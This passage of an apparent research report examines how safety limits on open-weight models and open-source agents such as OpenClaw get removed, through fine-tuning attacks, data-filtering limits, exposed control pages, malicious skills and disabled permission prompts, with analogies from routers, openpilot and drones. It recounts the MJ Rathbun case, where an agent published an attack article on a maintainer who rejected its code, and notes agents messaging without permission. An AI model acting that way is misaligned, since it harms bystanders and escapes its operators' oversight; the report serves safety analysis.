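*TamperBench* (2026) later ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models and also found current defences of this type largely unsuccessful. It cites an observation that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when others test them.

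Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens if the attacker keeps training the model. They applied six defences to each of four models with seven or eight billion parameters, and attacked every combination at three learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), for 72 runs. Each attack used 9,000 harmful examples and lasted 3,375 steps. A separate model scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

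The model became more harmful in all 72 runs. The average rise in harmfulness, 0.372, is better evidence than that count, because the smallest rise was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference.

One defence, VAA, withstood the attack on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never went above 0.069. But even before the attack, Zephyr scored only 0.425 on general ability with the defence, against 0.664 without it. VAA also hampered the attack on another model, Qwen3. That model became more harmful, but its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which made it much less useful to the attacker. The researchers ran each combination only once and with a single set of harmful examples, so they can't rule out that VAA on Zephyr would also fail under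 a longer attack.

Whoever releases the model has to finalise the defence before release, and the attacker then chooses how long to train the model. An attacker can run 10,000 training steps against a defence designed to survive 5,000. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who host a model themselves may also be able to get past its safeguards without changing the weights.

### Never teaching the model

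Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which should take more work than uncovering something it has already learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective pipeline passed suspicious documents to a small classifier, which allowed some back in. This pipeline used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. On biothreat questions where they could not compare the possible answers, the filtered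 models scored no better than chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning this material, and the filtering lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also didn't teach them the filtered material, though it quickly wore away the safeguards added later. An operator who retrains a filtered model for a harmless purpose is therefore unlikely to undo the filtering.

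However, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much work. All four of their fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. This may be too low, because it assumes that 10,000 steps are enough to restore the lost knowledge, and the models in the original experiment were still resistant at that point. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, many people could afford it.

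The data may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used a dataset of 24,453 documents, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating it and the related tests. They expect a collection of truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble, though they did not measure how good the data has to be.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the removed data is easy to find. Biologists use protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, to predict things like the effect of a mutation. The researchers trained such models, with up to three billion parameters, on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger the model, the more the filtering reduced its performance on viral proteins. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences, which came from a standard biological database, and recovered almost all of the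 lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so it would presumably be higher for a large language model, but even a hundredfold increase would leave it below $8,000. How well filtering lasts seems to depend mostly on how hard the missing data is to obtain.

Better filters may widen the gap. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Token filtering also withstood adversarial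 fine-tuning ten times better than a leading method for making a trained model forget. However, these models are small, and starting with less medical knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model hard to retrain.

### What a filtered model can still do

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering could make models "naive" and unable to detect malicious use. There is some evidence for this. Two earlier studies discussed by O'Brien and colleagues filtered out toxic and generally harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety training.

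O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge. They suggest that a tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick it up almost anywhere. The model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Rathi and Radford's results fit this hypothesis fairly well, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did. That answers part of Ethayarajh's worry, but recognising that a question is about medicine is easier than recognising that an ordinary-looking request is part of a crime.

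The distinction between knowledge and tendencies limits what filtering can do for agents. A model doesn't need rare expertise to send ten thousand unwanted emails, pretend to be human or delete somebody's files. It only has to write messages and run commands, and an agent that couldn't do those things would be useless. Filtering might keep an agent from helping with a biological weapon, but it can do almost nothing to replace a message cap that the operator has deleted from the harness.

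O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biological threats and tested models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage, which a harness with a web search tool could supply automatically. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when given the passage, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning and the passage together.

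This objection is also limited, because a person with a browser can find the same information as a search tool, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model then adds little. Their argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can read hundreds of pages, combine them and act on the result while its operator is asleep.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst version

Most of the studies so far test whether a safeguard survives. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that the safeguards would fail and asked how dangerous the model could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who has technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who can't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training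 methods to remove the model's refusals and then make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The researchers cut the model's refusal rate for unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. It then did slightly better than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three. For hacking, they gave it a terminal and trained it on 264 security puzzles, which barely helped. Without hints, neither the model nor o3 solved any of the exercises that simulate an attack on a whole network.

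OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but it tried hard to make the model dangerous and had an outside organisation, SecureBio, run some of the biology tests. The conclusion applies to that model in 2025, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued.

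The study also offers weak evidence that partially filtering the pretraining data did little. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. But once the researchers had removed its refusals, the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the same cut. The evidence is weak because the two models may differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all of the relevant text, saw a much larger effect from filtering.

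### From harmful answers to harmful actions

Nearly all of these experiments measure what a model writes in reply to a question. The biosecurity tests use multiple-choice questions that researchers chose as safe substitutes for dangerous knowledge. The harmfulness scores come from a model that judges how helpful an answer looks. To do harm, an agent has to choose a series of actions, carry them out with tools and recover when something goes wrong.

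How often a model refuses can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The original gpt-oss never refused on the hacking tests, but it did poorly, mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Counting refusals would have made it look more dangerous than it was. Counting refusals could also understate the danger if a model declines to explain a crime but carries out its separate steps when a harness presents them as routine tasks.

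The models in the filtering experiments could hardly have shown either effect. O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions, because the models only needed to answer test questions. They could not be expected to handle an agent task in OpenClaw, such as tidying an inbox. It remains uncertain how filtering would work in a model good enough to run an agent.

A few of the experiments kept the model the same and changed what surrounded it. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they added the passages. Wallace and colleagues tried a harness that had the model propose several next actions and pick the best one, which improved its hacking scores only slightly. They note that other researchers have gained more from elaborate harnesses that track progress and divide the work between several agents, so they may have underestimated the risk by using a simple one.

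Those changes were meant to make the model more capable. To measure the effect of an operator's edit, researchers would have to run one model in a published harness, run it again in a copy without the approval prompts and safety wording, and count the harmful actions in each run. The fine-tuning studies described here don't include that comparison. Repeating it with both a hosted model and an altered open-weight model would show how much of an agent's restraint comes from the harness and how much from the model.

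## What has been observed of agents in use

Most field evidence on how people run open-source agents comes from security companies, which began counting OpenClaw installations on the public internet in late January 2026. OpenClaw's Gateway has a control page where the operator can chat with the agent and change its settings. By default, only a browser on the same machine can open it. If the operator makes the page reachable from the internet, these companies can find it by scanning and recognise it by its title or icon.

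An exposed control page can give a stranger control of the agent. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of these pages on 25 January. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file, and gained full control of the container the agent ran in by typing requests into the chat.

### Why the counts differ

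Published counts of exposed installations range from about 20,000 to half a million, partly because the companies counted different things. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a search for web pages with either of the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, in the title. The project had been renamed OpenClaw a day before the count, so the search would have missed pages that already had the new name. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and most of the servers it found were offline. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by João Cruz of the security company Bitsight, describes daily scans of OpenClaw's default port (the numbered channel on which it normally accepts connections). His total includes every distinct installation the scans found, even those that had since gone offline.

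SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, counted OpenClaw instances exposed online by looking for the software's icons and for related certificates and domain names, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an outside review of its report. Its first count was more than 40,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*), and a later one was more than 135,000 (Constantinescu, 2026, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*). VentureBeat reported the highest figure, from a live Censys search that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran during an interview. A week later, the security blog CyberDesserts also searched Censys and found far fewer (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026).

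| Date in 2026 | Installations | Who reported it | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Pages titled with one of the two earlier names |
| 4 February (published) | 24,478 | Cyera | Distinct servers in Shodan, most of them not online |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | Distinct installations on the default port, added up over daily scans |
| 9 February (published) | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine | SecurityScorecard's first count, on 28,663 internet addresses |
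| 12 February (published) | Over 135,000 | Constantinescu | SecurityScorecard's later count |
| 24 March | "Almost half a million" | VentureBeat | Maor's live Censys search, exact query not given |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Censys search limited to installations scanned since 30 March |

SecurityScorecard says in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that it found more than 40,000 installations in its first 24 hours of scanning. It attributes the later increase in its total to growing adoption, but some of that increase probably came from the scan continuing to find installations that were already there.

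The half-million figure is the least reliable. Maor said he had seen 230,000 installations a week earlier, so the number would have had to double in one week and then fall by almost seven-eighths in the next. He more likely used a broader search than CyberDesserts did, perhaps one that included old records. CyberDesserts published its exact query, so its figure is easier to check. Even so, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify AI agents, repeated the half-million figure months later.

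CyberDesserts calculates that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, and partly credits the security warnings. It compares SecurityScorecard's count with one from Censys, so some of the fall may come from the difference in method. CyberDesserts also points out that closing the port removes an agent from the count without changing what the agent can do.

### How the installations came to be exposed

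Most of the exposed installations Censys found still required a token for access, which works like a password, though Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as the token. Versions from before the project took its current name could run without authentication. Many of these were still in use in February, when 78% of the installations in SecurityScorecard's first count displayed one of the older names.

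Estimates of how many installations could be taken over also vary. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of the first 40,214 installations it found, or 32%, as open to remote takeover. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) found over 17,500 that were vulnerable to one flaw. The researcher Maor Dayan, whose work Conscia summarises, found 42,665 exposed installations and verified that 5,194 of them, or 12%, were vulnerable. The developers had already fixed the flaw counted in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* and the others SecurityScorecard cited, but each operator had to install the update.

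Cruz describes how an ordinary operator might end up with an exposed agent. The operator rents a cheap server and, to reach the agent from anywhere, chooses the setup option that accepts outside connections. The control page then does not work over an unencrypted connection, and the error message mentions a setting that gets around this but also disables the check that identifies the operator's device. Other operators put a second program, called a reverse proxy, in front of the Gateway, which makes every visitor appear to be on the same machine as the Gateway. Some operators accepted outside connections by default because they used the configuration supplied for Docker, a common tool for running software in containers.

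Exposure is therefore evidence of careless operation. The scans don't show that operators deliberately removed limits that protect other people. Some of the operators Cruz describes deliberately turned off a safety check to reach their own agent, but that check had mainly protected the operators themselves. This suggests that operators will remove a check if it blocks something they want to do, especially when the error message includes instructions for doing so.

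### Malicious add-ons

Operators can also change what an agent does by installing skills, which can include code as well as instructions. Anyone could publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's community marketplace. Fortune (2026) reported an early count of 14 that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. Cyera reports that the security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, nearly 12%. A single campaign was responsible for 335 of them. Their professional-looking documentation told users to install an extra component containing malware that could steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

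Koi's count of malicious skills had reached 824 by mid-February, according to VentureBeat. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) later gave a figure of 1,184, when ClawHub had more than 13,700 skills. VentureBeat also reports that the security company Snyk found critical flaws in 13.4% of 3,984 skills, but a skill can have such flaws without being malicious. None of these figures shows how many people installed the skills.

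A skill can run with the agent's own permissions, so a malicious skill could loosen the agent's limits without the operator knowing. If researchers found an agent with its approvals switched off, they couldn't assume that the operator had switched them off.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw failures by the type of weakness behind them. Access problems, which include weak authentication and agents that exceeded their permissions, were the largest group at 35.3%. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram said it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Unwanted exposure made up 18.4%, and injection, which includes hidden instructions that hijack the agent, made up 16.7%. But people tend to report failures that surprise them, so an operator who removed a message cap and was happy with the result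 would have no reason to file a report.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun harmed someone who had no part in running it. The agent had submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh believes the article was meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

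Shambaugh investigated the agent and found that it was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's article appeared eight hours into this stretch. The agent posted an apology before the stretch ended, but the article stayed up.

The operator came forward anonymously several days later and called the project a social experiment. They had wanted to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to blog about its work so they could follow along. They gave it very little supervision. When it told them about a comment on one of its code changes, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they hadn't ordered the article or read it before it went up, and that when the agent reported the angry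 reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh, which applied only if the experiment had "personally harmed" him. They didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak their personal data, but this didn't protect Shambaugh. A person reading the article before publication might have stopped it, but the operator had told the agent to handle such things alone. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which would have made it harder for any provider to notice a problem. Nothing in the operator's account suggests that they changed OpenClaw's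 code.

### The instruction file

The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, much of which follows OpenClaw's default version. Both versions tell the agent to have opinions and to try to work things out before asking for help, and invite it to update the file as it learns who it is.

The default also tells the agent to be careful with anything public, such as emails and posts, and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. MJ Rathbun's version has neither instruction. Its "only real rule" is not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and it permits everything else. It also calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to champion free speech and not to let humans or AI intimidate it.

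Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It has none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model to ignore its training, and no line tells the agent to be malicious. But someone or something had removed the instructions to ask first and to be careful in public, which are the ones most relevant to what happened to him. We can't know whether they would have stopped the article, because a model can ignore its instructions.

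It is unclear whether the operator or the agent edited the file. Some lines look like a person wrote them, with "Your" for "You're" and a misspelling of "amendment". Other lines read like AI writing, and the default file invites the agent to edit it. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had been added or changed. They also said that early on the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up ideas.

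These clues are hard to reconcile. The misspelling is in the free-speech line, one of the two whose origin the operator couldn't explain. The operator might have written the line and forgotten it, or might have wanted to seem less responsible. The agent might also have copied the mistake from somewhere. A dated history of the file would help, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward. The agent published its own copy of the file, which matched the operator's but lacked the last several lines. That copy doesn't show who wrote which lines.

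### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh considered three explanations on The Shamblog and gave odds for each. He thought it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator directing or approving it. The agent had researched and written long posts one after another, faster than a person could have, and the posts contained obvious factual errors of the kind models make. The writing also looked machine-made, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and wandered more. The agent's apology and the lack of further attacks didn't fit trolling.

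Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the operator ordered the article or saw it coming and approved it. The operator was anonymous, nobody could verify their story, and the only activity records were from GitHub. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. They might also have wanted attention or money, since someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within a couple of hours of the story spreading. Shambaugh thought opportunists were more likely to have created it.

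The remaining 5% was for a human posing as an agent, who either wrote the article or prompted a chatbot to write it. No agent was known to have done anything like this before, and an early study had estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from humans pretending to be bots.

These estimates are from Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, but he set out the evidence against his preferred explanation fairly. The 59 hours are good evidence that a program was probably at work, but weaker evidence that it acted alone, because an operator can order an attack in one short message. Shambaugh thinks that whether the agent acted alone matters less than people suppose, because an agent that can do this by accident would make it easy to do on purpose. He is right about the danger to others, but the answer matters more for deciding which limit failed. An operator who orders an attack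 has to be restrained from outside, while a working approval prompt might have stopped an agent acting alone.

### The Claude Code source exposure

MJ Rathbun's operator could change the agent just by editing a text file. People were also quick to copy and change the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's closed coding agent, after it leaked in March 2026. Anthropic had accidentally included a debugging file in an update, and anyone could use it to recover the readable source code. The leak exposed the harness but not the weights of the Claude models. Copies spread on GitHub within hours, and some developers began rewriting the program in other languages. Some of the altered copies had restrictions removed. Anthropic blamed human error and sent GitHub copyright notices to have copies taken down.

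Anthropic could object to people sharing the code because it had never licensed them to do so. OpenClaw's developers have licensed everyone to share theirs, so they couldn't use copyright in the same way against a fork that removes a safety limit. The exposure doesn't show how many people used an altered copy of Claude Code, or what they did with it.

### How often people switch off permission prompts

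The best figures on permission prompts also come from Claude Code. Its default at the time was to ask before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study Anthropic published in February 2026, in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

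The data cover interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text. Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent and adjust its settings to their preferences. The figures count sessions rather than people, so the 20% for new users could mean that a fifth of them never see a prompt, or that most turn prompts off occasionally. The figures also don't show how many of those sessions ran in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is much less risky.

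Users who leave permission prompts on may not read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and cites the figure as a sign that manual review can become a habit. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, but someone who approves that often can easily stop paying attention.

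Partly for that reason, in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans. In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action and interrupts the user only if the action looks risky. Anthropic says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that can work longer without interruption. The change also makes later figures harder to interpret, because a session without manual approval may now reflect only the default setting.

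No comparable figures seem to exist for OpenClaw, or for how often operators of any agent turn off sandboxing. OpenClaw starts with command approvals and sandboxing off, so the number of operators who turn them on would be more useful. Claude Code's users are also mostly programmers, and may treat approval prompts differently from people whose agents handle their email.

### What can be counted

Forks and downloads are easier to count than edits to safety limits. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported over 11,500 forks of OpenClaw in about a week, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reported more than 360,000 GitHub stars by May. These figures show a great deal of interest in the project, but they do not show how many people removed a limit. Creating a fork takes a couple of clicks, and people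 often do it to propose a fix or keep a copy.

An operator can edit the agent on their own machine without making a public fork, which leaves no public trace. Internet scans wouldn't reveal the edit either, because an agent with its message cap deleted can have the same control page as any other. The scans also miss agents whose operators keep that page closed to the internet, as the developers recommend.

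The field evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate of the share of operators who remove safety limits. The MJ Rathbun case shows that an agent with a loosened instruction file can harm a stranger, but the case became public because the agent's target was able to investigate it and wrote about what he found. Developers could ask operators to let the software report its settings, as many programs do. But that would count only the operators who agreed, and anyone who edits the code can also delete the reporting.

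## What happened with other devices whose owners can edit safety software

Owners of routers, cars, insulin pumps and drones were bypassing software safety limits well before anyone did so with an AI agent. Manufacturers and regulators responded in different ways, and the results give some idea of what to expect with agents.

### Wi-Fi routers

A Wi-Fi router's firmware, the software stored on the device, sets its radio's frequency and power. Some owners replace the manufacturer's firmware with open-source firmware, such as OpenWrt or DD-WRT, to get extra features or keep receiving security fixes. They can also use it to transmit at illegal power levels or on channels that weather radars use. The interference affects people who depend on those frequencies, and the owner may never notice it.

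In March 2014 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered manufacturers to secure the software of 5 GHz devices against modification, so that the devices would keep operating as authorised. It let manufacturers choose the method but required them to explain it when they applied for approval. In its guidance for applicants, *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices* (2014), the FCC asked in general terms how they prevented unauthorised changes. In March 2015 it revised the guidance to ask how they prevented "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". A manufacturer could easily take that question as an instruction to block DD-WRT altogether.

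In August 2015, the FCC proposed extending its rules on radio software to a much broader range of devices (FCC, 2015). The Register's *America's crackdown on open-source Wi-Fi router firmware* (2015) quotes a passage saying that third parties should not be allowed to modify a device without getting their own certification. That requirement would have been a heavy burden for volunteer projects.

More than 1,000 people objected through a website run by the digital rights group EFF. OpenWrt and DD-WRT signed a joint objection, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects. The network engineer Dave Täht, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf and others submitted another comment proposing nearly the opposite rule, requiring vendors to publish the source code that controls the radio.

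In November, the FCC's chief engineer, Knapp (2015), replied in *Clearing the Air on Wi-Fi Software Updates* that the agency had never meant to block all open-source firmware. He conceded that the DD-WRT question had caused confusion and announced new guidance that covered only modifications that would take a device outside its approved radio settings.

The manufacturer TP-Link blocked all third-party firmware. TP-Link (2016) said it did this to meet the 5 GHz rules, which applied to its routers from 2 June 2016, but acknowledged that the rules did not prohibit such firmware. The Linux news site LXer points out that manufacturers could also comply by limiting what third-party firmware could do, but blocking all of it was presumably less work.

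In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 over a violation caused by its own software, not by hobbyists' changes. According to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*, several of its routers had a user setting that allowed them to exceed their approved power on certain restricted channels. The setting let users select a country other than the one the router was in. Reports disagree about which band the routers used. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) says 2.4 GHz, while CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) says 5 GHz.

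CommLawBlog also reports that the FCC thought TP-Link had gone too far by blocking every software change. As part of the settlement, TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and chip manufacturers so that owners could install other firmware again. Developers would first have to show TP-Link that their firmware couldn't reach the frequency or power controls.

The FCC had wanted to protect a few radio settings, but for a time TP-Link's customers could not replace any of the software. A similar problem arose in 2026 with manufacturers' own updates. In March the FCC added most foreign-made routers to a list of equipment it will not approve, and its rules restricted changes to listed models it had already approved. The FCC (2026) had to waive this restriction until at least March 2027 so that manufacturers could keep fixing security flaws. It later extended the waiver to 2029, according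 to CEPRO's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029*.

### openpilot

openpilot, from the company comma.ai, is open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver watches the road. It is the closest parallel to an open-source agent, because a neural network helps decide what to do, ordinary code carries it out, and a mistake can injure people who never chose to use it.

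One of the limits in Comma.ai's self-driving software is driver monitoring, which uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018) describes that year's version, which showed a visual alert if the driver looked away for more than two seconds and gently began to slow the car after six.

Other limits restrict how openpilot can move the car. comma.ai's *Safety* page requires that the driver always be able to take over at once by braking or pressing the cancel button, and that the car not change course too quickly for the driver to react. With the steering command at its maximum, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

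Driver monitoring runs in openpilot's main software, but a separate circuit board called the panda enforces the limits on movement. The panda connects the main device to the car's internal network. An undated comma.ai post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains that the panda stops accepting driving commands as soon as the driver brakes. openpilot also uses the carmaker's driver-assistance commands, so the car's own safety limits also apply.

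This separation let comma.ai give owners a good deal of freedom. In the post, the company invites them to change the neural networks, interface, tuning and sensors, as long as they leave the panda code and driver monitoring alone. Agent developers could similarly put the mail credential and message cap on a small separate machine, so operators could experiment with the rest of the harness without accidentally breaking the cap.

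The owner can still edit the panda's firmware. The README for *opendbc*, the project that contains the panda's safety code, says that the panda starts in a silent mode, in which it sends nothing to the car. The released firmware disables some of the other modes, but anyone can enable them by compiling and installing their own version. The separate board therefore protects against faults in the main software, but it can't stop an owner who is determined to change its limits.

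comma.ai's policy on forks is on its *Safety* page. Forks must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive movement. A fork may change the panda's safety code, but it then loses the right to use the openpilot trademark and has to keep and pass the full set of safety tests, including new tests for whatever it changed. If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans both its developer and its users from the company's servers.

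The test requirement seems especially useful for agents. openpilot's licence allows people to publish a fork that fails the tests, but anyone with the code can run the tests and see that it fails. An agent developer could also publish tests that check whether a fork still asks before deleting mail, but these would not cover an operator's private edits.

Some forks follow the policy. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* adopts comma.ai's rules and also bans violators from sunnypilot's own channels. Forbidden changes include weakening driver monitoring and stopping the brake pedal from disengaging speed control. Other forks accept the penalty for breaking the policy. Apilot's README says comma.ai has listed the fork as unsafe, probably because of changes to driver monitoring, and warns that comma.ai will ban any device that uploads data. Users can avoid the ban by not uploading.

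comma.ai has also used lawyers. A forum thread, *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, reproduces a letter demanding that a user stop feeding openpilot a false speed to change how it steered. The user had discussed the modification publicly, and the letter said they might be planning to sell related services. The letter relied partly on comma.ai's terms of service. The MIT licence would have been little help, since it permits modification.

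It is not clear how many people drive with weakened versions. In *Comma AI self driver assistant*, a thread on a Ford truck forum, an anonymous poster claims at least one seller offers copies of comma.ai's device with no driver-facing camera and the safety code disabled. Nobody in the thread verifies this. The posters think drivers more often hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, which defeats a safety check without changing any code.

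### Home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and too much can kill them. In the 2010s some of them began building systems that read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust an insulin pump automatically. OpenAPS and Loop, the best-known projects, publish their code for users to install and alter. The software limits how much insulin it may add, but users choose some of those limits and can change the rest by editing the code.

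The clinical results were good. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 97 children and adults to either an open-source system based on OpenAPS or a sensor and pump without automatic dosing. Over 24 weeks, the share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Neither group had any severe episodes of low blood sugar.

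The researchers supplied the software and trained the participants, so the trial doesn't show how safe the systems are after users edit them. Lum and colleagues (2021) followed 558 people who had started using Loop on their own. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months, and they reported far fewer severe episodes of low blood sugar than before. But the study had no comparison group, and people who build their own medical device are probably unusually careful.

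In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about unauthorised dosing systems after one user needed treatment for an insulin overdose. Unauthorised software had misread the signal from an approved sensor and passed falsely high glucose values to the user's dosing system. The FDA advised people not to use such combinations but did not stop them from building their own. In January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop that the non-profit Tidepool had put through the normal review.

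Regulators could be patient because most of these users were risking their own health and had a strong reason to notice mistakes. But the person who chooses the software isn't always the one at risk, since some parents install these systems for their children.

### DJI drones

DJI, a Chinese company, makes many of the world's consumer drones. In 2013 it introduced a system to keep them away from places such as airports and prisons. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas and would not enter them (Fortune, 2015). A pilot with a good reason to fly there could ask DJI to unlock the area. This required a DJI account, and sometimes a verified phone number, according to Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*.

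DJI's software was closed, but in 2017 some hobbyists found ways to switch off its restrictions. DJI then issued updates to block those methods.

On 13 January 2025 DJI itself removed the no-fly-zone restrictions from most of its drones in the US. The app now shows a warning, and the pilot decides whether to continue. The change covered airports, power stations and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. DJI had already done the same in the UK and several EU countries in 2024.

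DJI (2025) explained that it had added the limit voluntarily because there were few drone rules in 2013. Aviation authorities had since mapped the restricted areas and begun to enforce their own rules. They could also identify drones in flight through Remote ID, a system in which a drone broadcasts its identity and position. DJI argued that control should return to the pilot because the pilot is legally responsible.

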